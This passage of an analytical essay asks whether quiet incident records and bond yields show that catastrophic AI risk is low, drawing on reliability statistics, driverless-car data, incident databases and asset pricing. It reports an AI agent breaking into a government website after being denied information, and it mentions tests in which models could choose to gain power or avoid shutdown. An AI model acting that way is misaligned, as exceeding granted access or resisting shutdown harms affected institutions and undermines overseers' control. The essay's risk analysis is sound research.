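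Near misses are another source of evidence about the risk. If there are two a year and one in a hundred turns into a catastrophe, the risk is about 2 percent a year. Four years without a catastrophe could not have established that figure. But the one-in-a-hundred rate also has to be estimated, and for a new kind of event there may be no good basis for it. Reasonable people can then defend very different priors, and reporting the answer under several of them is more honest than presenting one as neutral.

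### Testing software for a billion hours

Engineers ran into the same limit with flight-control software. A common target in civil aviation is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded that testing could not establish reliability at this level.

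Butler and Finelli argued that having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote doesn't get around the problem. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours and the failures were independent, two would very rarely fail together. But separately written programs may fail on the same inputs, and Butler and Finelli argued that showing they don't would take as much testing as verifying the original target directly.

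Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion with Bayes's rule in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If a program whose reliability is almost unknown beforehand runs for a thousand hours without failing, it has only about an even chance of running for another thousand. Anyone who believes after a year of testing that a program fails once in a billion hours must have had strong reasons to believe it before the test.

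### Driverless miles

Road deaths are common enough that a record without any can realistically be long enough to be informative. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate was no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles if it were about the same as for human drivers, because the estimate requires nearly a hundred deaths.

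Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, has now almost covered the first distance, with 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 by its own count. But people have died in crashes that involved its cars. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* describes the first such crash, in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding SUV caused a pileup that included an empty Waymo stopped at a red light. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reports that a motorcyclist died in September 2025 after hitting the back of a Waymo and landing in the path of another car.

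With two deaths, the 95 percent upper limit is about 6.3/n, or 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, instead of 3/n. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* gives the human rate as 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014, so the true death rate could still be higher than that of human drivers. Waymo also considers its mileage too low for a statistical test on deaths.

The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. Three of its five cities had no such crashes.

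| City | Miles (millions) | Human rate per million miles | Crashes expected at the human rate | Chance of none at that rate | Upper limit per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 10.1 | 0.004% | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 3.6 | 3% | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 1.9 | 15% | 0.35 |

Human drivers would have matched the clean record in Atlanta about one time in seven, so that record alone is weak evidence. The Los Angeles record is several thousand times more likely if the rate is one tenth of the human rate than if it equals the human rate. Even someone who started with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the human rate should now favour the lower rate. When there are many trials, a stable process and a known rate for comparison, the absence of an event is strong evidence that it is rare, and a sceptic who dismisses it as luck is also mistaken.

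An independent study found a smaller but still large advantage for a broader class of crashes. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, estimates that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police than human drivers did. The study covers about 50 million miles. In Austin, where the sample was small, it estimates that Waymo's cars had 4 percent more.

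### Where the limit breaks down

The rule of three assumes a constant hazard rate. If the risk changes, a clean record only limits the sum of the past risks to about 3, and puts no limit on next year's. The risk of a Mexican devaluation rose as the central bank's reserves fell, regardless of how many years had passed without one. The risk of human driving also changed during the pandemic, when the American death rate rose from 1.11 to 1.37 per 100 million miles, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026).

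Waymo's software changes with every release, and the company pools nearly all its miles because smaller groups would give less statistical power. Pooling is a sensible way to measure the service's overall effect, but it can hide a fault in the latest version. If a new release has covered 20 million miles without a serious crash, the upper limit on its serious-crash rate, based on those miles alone, is 0.15 per million miles. This is only modestly below the human benchmark of 0.21, while the limit for all releases together is about 0.03.

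Analysts caution that the self-driving cars travel only on pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026). A clean record on those roads does not put an upper limit on the risk on snowy mountain roads. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) treats how much weight an old record deserves in a new operating area as a problem for insurers.

Trials also have to be independent. Understanding AI reports that the Chinese robotaxi service Apollo Go appeared to shut down suddenly in Wuhan in April 2026. Its cars stopped across the city, some on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Apollo Go had announced more than 118 million driverless miles by then, but those miles are not independent trials of a fault that can stop every car at once. If such a fault has the same chance of appearing each year, six years without one rule out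 only yearly risks above 39 percent, whatever the fleet's size.

We can't calculate a limit without knowing n, the exposure. Tesla reported no injury crashes from its robotaxis between August 2025 and mid-March 2026. But IIHS says that American companies have to report crashes, not miles, and that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Having no injury crashes would be impressive over 100 million miles but would mean almost nothing over 100,000.

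Estimates of the total miles for all companies are rough. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) divides Waymo's 170 million miles through December 2025 by its market share, which is 49 percent in one source and 68 percent in another. The total could therefore be 347 million or 250 million miles, and any limit calculated from it is uncertain by the same proportion.

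Finally, people have to agree on what counts as an event, and notice it when it happens. IIHS judged that only 22 percent of 736 reported crashes with the automation engaged were serious enough for a typical driver to report to the police. Fault complicates the count of deaths. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (August 2026) reported a death in Dallas in which another car struck the man before he hit the Waymo. A comparison with all human drivers should include such deaths, since the human rate does. An estimate of how often the software kills people would leave many of them out, but would then have to be compared with a human rate that also excludes deaths in which the driver was not at fault.

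Like police data, Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. In October 2025, a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways took a wrong route onto one and stopped in a traffic lane. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Because nothing touched the Waymo, this crash does not count against Waymo in the comparison.

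If a record captures only a fraction d of events, the limit rises from 3/n to 3/(nd), so a record that misses half of them needs twice the exposure to give the same limit. If d is unknown, the record may be clean only because nobody was looking for events.

### When one event can outweigh all the others

Even a valid limit on how often catastrophes happen does not limit the expected loss, which is their frequency times their average size. A record with no catastrophes contains no information about their average size. Three hundred years without one limit the frequency to about 1 percent a year. If the average catastrophe costs $1 billion, the expected loss is at most $10 million a year, but if it costs $1 trillion, the limit is $10 billion a year.

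The problem is worst when the sizes of catastrophes follow a power law, as in Barro and Jin's work on economic disasters. Suppose every catastrophe costs at least $1 billion, and the chance that one costs more than x billion dollars is x^(−α). The average cost is then α/(α − 1) billion dollars if α is above 1, and infinite otherwise. It is $2 billion if α = 2 and $11 billion if α = 1.1. The same limit on how often catastrophes happen is compatible with all of these averages.

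With α = 1.1, half of the expected loss comes from catastrophes that cost more than $1,024 billion, and only one catastrophe in 2,048 is that large. A researcher who observed several hundred catastrophes could accurately estimate how often they occur, but would probably see none that large.

For some risks, a single event can do only limited harm. An ordinary car crash can kill only the people near it, so a low enough crash rate limits the expected number of deaths. A software fault that makes every car in a fleet malfunction at once could kill far more people, and the maximum death toll rises as the fleet grows.

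## Inferring the safety of AI from incident records without a catastrophe

Billions of people have used general-purpose AI since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. The known harms include fraud, fake videos, car crashes and suicides. But no AI system has caused a catastrophe, defined here as a single event that kills many thousands of people or does comparable damage. Some people conclude that the risk of catastrophe must be small.

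The argument is stronger than it may sound, because four years of AI contain an enormous amount of use. At a billion queries a day, language models would have answered about 1.5 trillion in that time. By the rule of three, a clean record of that length excludes any risk above about one catastrophe per 500 billion queries. To conclude that next year's risk is small as well, one needs five premises:

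1. The record is complete, so a catastrophe or a serious warning sign would appear in it.
2. The exposure is sufficient, so a high risk would probably have caused a catastrophe by now.
3. The hazard rate is stable, so the systems people use next year will be about as dangerous as those they have used so far.
4. Small incidents are informative about large ones.
5. The absence is not selected, so we would have a record to look at even if a catastrophe had happened.

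The growth of AI use and changes in the systems most weaken the argument that AI is safe because no catastrophe has been recorded. Better records would make the data more complete, but they would not solve either problem.

### What the databases collect

The two best-known records both rely mainly on the news. The AI Incident Database, which the researcher Sean McGregor began building in 2018, collects press reports that people submit and combines those about the same event into one entry. It held 1,200 incidents by October 2025 (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, 2026). Its editor, Atherton, counted 109 new entries from February to April 2026, the last of them number 1470 (*AI Incident Roundup*, 2026).

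The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a more automated monitor. A news service processes over 150,000 articles a day, and language models pick out events that fit the definitions in OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. An event is an incident if an AI system led to actual harm, and a hazard if the system could plausibly lead to it. By mid-November 2026, OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,000 incidents and hazards, roughly thirteen times as many as the AI Incident Database had in April.

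Much of this difference comes from what gets counted. The OECD's hazards for one day in November include Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts and a forecast that Germany will lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years. According to the AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”*, an “incident” in aviation is an event that substantially raises the risk of an accident, such as a small cockpit fire that the crew puts out. A count of events like that would be much more useful for estimating the risk of a disaster.

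According to *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), reports to the AI Incident Database rose by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, and there were more in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024. Reports of malicious use, mainly scams and disinformation, have grown eightfold since 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025. The OECD's count has also risen, but it has fallen as a share of all AI news.

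None of these trends measures risk. As Abraham and colleagues point out, a raw count mixes the frequency of harm per use, the amount of use, and the chance that someone notices and reports the harm. If use triples while harm per use halves, incidents rise by half even though each use has become safer.

### How much the record misses

Driverless cars in California offer a rare way to check how complete AI incident records are. Companies testing the cars there must report every collision within ten days, and must also report the miles they drive each year. In a study presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Abraham and colleagues compared these mandatory reports with the driverless-car entries in the AI Incident Database.

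They used each source separately to sort the months since 2019 into six phases, which range from no known incidents through rapid growth to a harm that is rare and under control. The two sources put a month in the same phase 15.3 percent of the time, when chance alone would produce 9.7 percent. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062.

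The database contained no driverless-car incidents in 54 percent of the months, although the mandatory reports included at least one collision in every month. The monthly counts from the two sources were only weakly correlated (r = 0.123), and allowing for delays of up to six months did not produce a significant correlation.

This was a hard test for the database, which has only 75 driverless-car incidents from more than ten years. Journalists also have little reason to cover a scraped bumper, so the database could miss incidents like that and still record a disaster. But the result does show that a month without entries is very weak evidence that no incidents happened.

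Abraham and colleagues learned more from the same entries by reading them. They could identify when Waymo and its competitor Cruise began driving in California, and when Cruise stopped after an accident in October 2023. They conclude that experts should interpret the data instead of leaving it to a statistical procedure. That seems right, but they already knew the industry's history, and nobody has comparable knowledge of a new kind of harm.

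The gap is far larger for harms that happen in private. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* estimates that in 2024, chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million conversations with American users. The AI Incident Database has two matching entries for that year. The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's figures to other companies' chatbots. But even if it were a hundred times too high, the database would include fewer than one in ten thousand cases.

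Companies know much more about AI incidents than they publish. McGregor (2026), the database's founder, explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that a careful internal account of what went wrong is the kind of evidence a plaintiff's lawyer would want. The law does little to counter this, because the European Union and California require reports of only the most serious incidents and don't require the authorities to publish them. Established reporting systems can do much better. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that American aviation authorities receive reports of 91 percent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife.

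A serious incident can stay out of the public record for months. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a website of the Australian health department after being denied information. Australian security agencies did not notice. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, in an email to a department's general address, and the prime minister made the break-in public two weeks later, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026).

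A catastrophe that killed thousands of people would be hard to overlook, although people might not realise that AI had caused it. The record is therefore probably complete for catastrophes but very incomplete for events that might warn of one.

### When exposure doubles every year

Suppose AI use doubles every year and the risk per unit of use stays the same. If the first year's use is one unit, the first four years total 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units, and the fifth year alone adds 16. The fifth year therefore carries more risk of a catastrophe than the whole record before it.

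Let s be the probability of getting through one unit of use without a catastrophe. The usual 95 percent convention rules out only those values of s for which s¹⁵ is below 0.05. At the limit, the probability of a catastrophe in the fifth year is

1 − s¹⁶ = 1 − 0.05^(16/15) ≈ 96 percent.

With constant use, the limit after four quiet years would be 53 percent. The next table gives the limit for other rates of growth.

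| Growth in use per year | Limit on next year's risk after 4 quiet years | After 20 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 14% |
| 10% | 61% | 30% |
| 50% | 85% | 78% |
| 100% | 96% | 95% |

If use keeps doubling every year, waiting longer barely lowers the upper limit on next year's risk, because next year's use will always be slightly more than all past use combined. The 1.5 trillion queries put a very low upper limit on the risk per query, but the limit for next year is that figure multiplied by an even larger number of queries.

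The 96 percent is an upper limit, not a forecast. A smaller risk illustrates the problem better. If the chance of a catastrophe was 1 percent in the first year, there was an 86 percent chance of four years without one, so the quiet record is unsurprising. But because use keeps growing, the same risk per unit of use gives a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe in the fifth year.

Doubling is not an extreme assumption. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* estimates that the number of Americans who use a chatbot in a given week grew sevenfold, from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. The number of users can't keep growing this fast because the population is limited. But use will grow faster than the number of users if each user starts to run several agents that work for hours.

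AI use can also grow without adding independent trials. If a flaw in one model could cause a catastrophe, a billion people using that model may amount to a single test of whether it has the flaw.

### Systems that keep changing

All these limits assume that each unit of use carries the same risk, but the systems change every few months. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks one aspect of this change by measuring models' time horizons. In early 2025, the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, meaning that they completed half of the tasks that would take a skilled person that long. METR's original chart shows horizons doubling every four months, or growing eightfold in a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities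 are improving rapidly*, updated the chart in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid part of the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Models have improved less at work that requires judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and that its staff considered none of the tests useful.

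A model that can work on its own for hours can do harm that a model from 2023 could not, whether by accident or because someone asks it to. The older models' record without a catastrophe therefore provides very little information about that harm. If only the most recent year's use resembles future use, the relevant exposure in the doubling example falls from 15 units to 8, and the upper limit on next year's risk rises from 96 to 99.8 percent.

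The pace of change may be increasing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, a leading AI company. Capabilities have recently advanced about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

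More capable systems are not necessarily more dangerous per use, as chatbot conversations about self-harm suggest. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* estimates that ChatGPT gave undesirable answers in about 60 percent of such conversations until July 2025, but in only 8 percent by the end of that year. Across all chatbots, these conversations tripled from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while those with a harmful answer grew only from 2.4 million to 4 million. The study estimates only a 59 percent probability that the rate of harmful answers really fell, because both figures are so uncertain.

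If the risk of a catastrophe grew by two thirds a year, as those harmful answers did, the limit after four years without a catastrophe would still be about 90 percent. If safety improved quickly enough to offset all the growth in use, the limit would go back to 53 percent. But there is no particular reason to expect a company's progress in reducing harmful advice to carry over to agents that break into computers.

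### From small harms to large ones

Small accidents are most informative about large ones when both have the same causes. A car that often brakes late will have many minor collisions and occasionally a fatal one. Most entries in AI incident databases do not share causes with a possible catastrophe. Records of a thousand scams with fake videos help predict the next scam, but they contain almost no information about whether an AI system could help someone make a biological weapon.

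Even among events of the same kind, extrapolating from small to large can go wrong. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* collects wars, famines, epidemics and other disasters that killed at least 0.1 percent of the world's population. Above 1 percent, events ten times as deadly are roughly a tenth as frequent. Events that killed at least 1 percent of humanity within a decade have occurred about twice a century since 1500, so this pattern implies that events killing at least 10 percent would occur about once in five centuries.

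The rule fails below 1 percent. It predicts 20 events per century that killed at least 0.1 percent, but about 8 occurred. Someone who applied the rule upwards from those 8 would have expected fewer than one event per century that killed at least 1 percent, when there were about two. The estimate may be too low because historians have probably lost track of many smaller disasters. An AI database that misses most minor incidents could likewise make large ones look rarer than they are.

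The premise that the absence of a catastrophe from the records is not a selection effect causes less trouble. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would leave no database, so the dispute over whether survival is evidence applies to that case. Any lesser catastrophe would leave witnesses. There is still a subtler selection effect, because people argue from a clean record only while it is clean. The case for the peso looked strongest in July 1976, after twenty-two years without a devaluation and shortly before the next one.

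### Where the comparison with the peso holds and where it fails

A long calm period can occur even when the risk of disaster is considerable, and an average over that period leaves out the event that matters most. Concluding from incident databases that AI is safe is the same mistake as concluding from two decades of fixed exchange rates that the peso was safe.

But the peso data contained more than a record of events. The discount on peso futures let a researcher see that people were worried, and roughly by how much, before anything happened. An incident database has no such price. It contains no catastrophes whether everyone fears one or nobody does. (Share and bond prices might reflect the risk, but that is a separate question.)

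Pooling data from different countries, as Barro did to study economic disasters, would also help little with AI. Brazil and Japan, for example, use many of the same models, so counting them separately would add few independent trials, and a catastrophe in one could easily affect the other.

The comparison can also mislead people who are worried about AI. In a peso problem, people's fears match the true probability of the event, but nobody knows the true probability of an AI catastrophe. Calling the clean record a peso problem therefore assumes that the danger is real, which is the point in dispute. A perfectly safe technology would produce the same record. Anyone who believes that the catastrophe is merely missing from the record needs a reason from outside it, such as the futures prices that economists had for the peso.

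### What the quiet years are worth

The quiet years do count against the most alarming views, such as an even chance of a catastrophe every year.

The absence of warning signs could be much stronger evidence than the absence of a catastrophe. Suppose one serious near miss in twenty turns into a catastrophe. A 5 percent yearly risk then implies about one near miss a year. At that risk, the chance of four years without a catastrophe is 81 percent, so the clean record alone is hardly evidence against it. But the chance of four years without even a near miss is about 2 percent. If we could be sure there had been no near misses, we could reject a 5 percent risk after only four years.

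This is the best version of the case for reassurance, but it depends on the record being complete. If the public learned of only one near miss in five, the chance of hearing about none in four years would be about 45 percent. There has also now been at least one warning sign, the break-in in Australia. The argument also rests on the assumption that a catastrophe would usually follow a series of near misses. That is reasonable for accidents with ordinary software, but less so for an attack by people who keep their failed attempts secret.

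The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to all numerical estimates of catastrophic AI risk because no past events are similar enough to provide a reliable frequency. Their objection is a good reason to treat the 96 percent above only as a demonstration of how little the record rules out. It applies equally to using the same record to put the risk close to zero.

### Near misses, reference classes and tests

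Since the records contain no catastrophe, estimates have to rely on substitutes, and near misses are the most direct. Wei and Heim define them as events that could have caused harm but did not. Australia's case comes close to that definition, because the agent acted without authorisation but reached information that the government described as not particularly sensitive.

Nobody knows what proportion of AI near misses would end in catastrophe. It could be one in twenty or one in a million. Near misses are still useful without that ratio. If companies reported every break-in by an agent, along with how many hours their agents had worked, we would at least know whether agents were becoming more or less likely to break in. Such reporting may be coming, since OpenAI has announced a new framework for disclosing these cases and Australia plans to require rapid reporting.

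Another substitute is a reference class, a group of past events similar enough to the missing one that their frequency can serve as a first estimate. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* puts the rate of events that kill at least 1 percent of humanity at about 2 percent a year. Nearly all of these events were wars, famines and epidemics, and no new technology directly caused one. Someone who classes AI with other new technologies will therefore start from a very low risk. The post argues that AI also resembles the things that caused catastrophes, because it can copy itself like a pathogen and might coordinate and seek power like an army.

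The resemblance is a reason for concern, but it is not enough to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. That would require knowing what proportion of new pathogens or organised groups went on to cause one, and a list of catastrophes includes only those that did. Most new pathogens kill few people, and nobody has a complete list of those.

Testing the models can reveal more than incident records do, at least for some kinds of failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong, et al., 2025) presents a way to estimate how often a model in wide use will do something it never did in testing. Tests normally record only whether the model misbehaved, but this method measures the probability that it would misbehave on each query. That probability may be one in a thousand for a query that the model seems to handle safely every time. Like the discount on the peso, it gives information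 about an event before the event happens.

Their method relies on how p, the probability of a bad answer to the riskiest of n queries, grows with n. Each time n increases tenfold, −log p tends to shrink by the same factor. Suppose p is one in a thousand for the riskiest of 100 queries and one in a hundred for the riskiest of 1,000. In base 10, −log p has dropped by a third, from 3 to 2. If it drops by a third with each further tenfold increase, it will be 1.33 for 10,000 queries, which makes p about 5 percent, and 0.89 for 100,000, which makes p about 13 percent. This rise could not be predicted just from seeing no bad answers in 1,000 queries.

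Jones and colleagues tested the method on several of Anthropic's models, using requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the forecasts were too low, and so falsely reassuring, 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions in which the model could choose to gain power or avoid being shut down, though a model's answers may differ from what it does when free to act.

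A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it is far better than anyone can get from the incident record. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for at most about a thousand times as many queries as they had sampled. Going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones is a millionfold extrapolation, and nobody has checked whether the regularity continues that far. They also assumed that real users ask the same kinds of question as testers, whereas attackers change their questions until something works. The method forecasts only how often a model will produce a specified behaviour, so someone has to think of the behaviour first and then work out separately how much damage it could do.

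## Whether market prices reveal the risk of an AI catastrophe

The discount on peso futures showed that traders feared a devaluation, and AI incident records contain nothing similar. But investors who buy long-term bonds and shares also lose money if they misjudge the distant future. If they feared an AI catastrophe, interest rates would be the most natural place to look for evidence of it.

### Why doom and plenty should both raise interest rates

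In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in an online post that anyone who expects transformative AI soon should also expect high real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. They developed the argument in a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), which considers two outcomes. In one, aligned AI does what people want and makes the world economy grow by more than 30 percent a year, and in the other, unaligned AI makes humanity extinct.

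People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save now and would rather borrow against their future income. People who expect to be dead in ten years have little reason to save either. In both cases there are fewer lenders and more borrowers, so real interest rates rise. In the simplest model,

real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly probability of extinction + γ × growth of consumption.

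With impatience at 1 percent, growth at 2 percent and γ = 1, the rate is 3 percent. A 5 percent yearly risk of extinction raises it to 8 percent. Without that risk, certain growth of 30 percent a year raises it to 31 percent. Real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when the post appeared. The post concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

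Low rates are good evidence that investors were not sure of either outcome, but much weaker evidence about whether they saw a moderate risk. At a real yield of 3 percent, a bond that pays $1 in 30 years costs about 41 cents. Suppose investors come to see a 10 percent chance that a dollar will be useless by then, because everyone is dead or has all they want. The bond loses 10 percent of its value, but its yield rises only to 3.36 percent. Even a 50 percent chance would raise the yield only to 5.4 percent. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Chow and colleagues cite, the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would end in extinction or something similarly bad. Investors could share that view with little effect on long-term rates.

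The evidence that growth raises interest rates is reasonably good. Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds, whose yields are real rates, and found that higher yields in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada preceded faster growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. These periods overlap heavily, and because the American data start in 1999, only about four starting years had a 20-year outcome by 2022. But tests using professional inflation forecasts for 89 countries gave similar results. According to *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026), the 2026 version of Chow and colleagues' paper finds that medium-term real rates rise with both expected and actual growth. It also allows for uncertainty about the future to lower rates, since more uncertain people may save more as a precaution.

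None of these countries grew at anything like 30 percent a year. Growth could also change what money can buy. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can mean different things. Having more of the same goods makes an extra dollar less valuable, but the prospect of a new good, such as a drug that slows ageing, could be a reason to save. The evidence on extinction is thinner still, so Chow and colleagues rely on studies of how people save when they expect to die sooner.

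### What else has pushed rates up

Interest rates are no longer low. In May 2026, the 30-year US government bond yield was above 5 percent and the 10-year yield was above 4.6 percent, according to Luzzetti and Raskin (2026) on Deutsche Bank's podcast *Macro MATTers*. If investors expected inflation of about 2.5 percent, the 30-year real yield was also about 2.5 percent. Long-term yields then rose notably over the summer, and BTRM's *Where Does the Warsh Fed Go from Here* (2026) attributes much of that rise to real rates.

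*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) studies the natural rate, the short-term real interest rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Many estimates of this rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. In the formula above, a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction would produce a rise of the same size.

Bond yields can rise for many less dramatic reasons. Governments are borrowing heavily, and the International Monetary Fund warned in October that their debts, AI companies' demand for capital and hedge funds' borrowing could together cause a disorderly jump in yields (Randall (2026), *IMF warns bond yields face disorderly spike on debt and AI risks*). Lustig (2026) argues that investors no longer pay as much extra for the safety of US government bonds, which also raises their yields. AI can raise rates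 without any catastrophe or explosive growth. The economist Tyler Cowen predicts that an AI boom will raise them because companies will need so much capital, but Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, expects AI to hold down inflation, which would allow lower rates.

Ordinary changes in saving and investment can easily hide a signal of 0.36 points. *What Next for r∗?* (Rachel, 2025) attributes a fall of about 5 points in the natural rate over recent decades to changes in the supply of and demand for capital.

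### Yields fall when new models come out

Researchers can isolate the effect of AI by looking at how yields change when news about it arrives. Andrews and Farboodi examined 30 releases of major models by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI from November 2022 to December 2025. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if investors thought that AI was bringing explosive growth or extinction closer.

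The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. They were not due to any one, two or three releases, and they remained large when Andrews and Farboodi controlled for economic surprises and other news. This is fairly strong evidence that bond investors react to AI, but it is hard to say what they are thinking. In a simple model with γ = 2, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 points a year or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or an economy without scarcity) by 0.098 points.

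The second reading is hard to believe if the effects lasted. Thirty falls of 0.098 points add up to 2.9 points, so investors in 2022 would have had to put the chance of an extreme outcome at 2.9 percent a year or more, unless other news kept raising their estimate between releases. Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations that don't require investors to expect slower growth. The gains from AI may go to rich households, who save much of their income and buy bonds. Or AI may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer.

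Christensen and Rudebusch added up the changes in the natural rate over three-day windows around AI news. Depending on the estimate, the rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in those windows during the first half of the decade, although it rose overall. Budget news accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and Federal Reserve meetings for none of it. Investors may absorb news about AI on other days, so AI could still have contributed to the rise. But it would be a mistake to treat higher rates since 2020 as a sign that investors have begun to fear extinction.

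### Different futures, the same interest rate

Even if AI were the only thing that moved interest rates, they would not reveal which outcome investors expected. A safe bond is worth more when investors expect to need the money, and less when they expect to have no use for it. The next table shows how much five events would change the safe real rate if each had a 1 percent chance of happening each year and γ were 4.

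| Event | Value of a dollar afterwards, relative to normal | Change in the safe real rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | +1.0 |
| An economy without scarcity | 0 | +1.0 |
| A boom that raises everyone's consumption by half | 0.2 | +0.8 |
| A boom that leaves the typical investor 25 percent poorer | 3.2 | −2.2 |
| A collapse that cuts everyone's consumption by 40 percent | 7.7 | −6.7 |

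The best and worst outcomes of AI have the same effect on the interest rate. Disasters that people survive have the opposite effect from extinction, and a much larger one at the same probability. If investors saw a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction from AI and a 0.15 percent yearly risk of a 40 percent collapse, the two effects would cancel out.

Comparing the prices of two assets does not reveal the risk of extinction either. Andrews and Farboodi point out that if both assets pay on the same future date, a higher risk of extinction lowers their prices in the same proportion. The ratio of the prices therefore depends only on scenarios in which money still matters. A change in the ratio can show that investors have revised their views about those scenarios.

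Share prices are no easier to interpret. Chow and colleagues note that faster growth raises future profits but also the interest rate at which investors discount them, so shares could rise or fall. Fear of extinction lowers share prices, but many other things do too.

### Can anyone profit from being right?

Market prices reflect information because people who have it can profit by trading on it. A trader who correctly predicted the peso's devaluation could collect in Chicago and spend the profit, but nobody would be alive to collect on a correct prediction of extinction. The only way to gain is to borrow and spend beforehand, and most people borrow at rates too high to make that worthwhile. If the risk is 10 percent over 30 years, the 30-year rate is too low by about 0.36 percentage points, and most households pay more than that above the government's rate.

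A large investor could bet against long-term bonds and hope that others come to share the fear while money is still useful. At a real yield of 2.5 percent, a 30-year bond would lose 10 percent of its price if everyone accepted a 10 percent risk. But if the yield fell by one point for an unrelated reason, the bond would gain about a third and the investor would lose heavily. Few people would take that bet, so the risk could remain underpriced for a long time.

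Traders could also judge the risk to the peso more easily, because Mexico had devalued before, in 1954, and their contracts came due within about a year. Human extinction has no precedent, and investors who misjudge its risk don't lose money to better-informed rivals in the meantime. Low interest rates may also just reflect when investors expect advanced AI to arrive. In a survey that Chow and colleagues cite, the median AI researcher expected human-level machine intelligence before 2050, while the median economist expected it after 2070.

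### Should worried people short the market?

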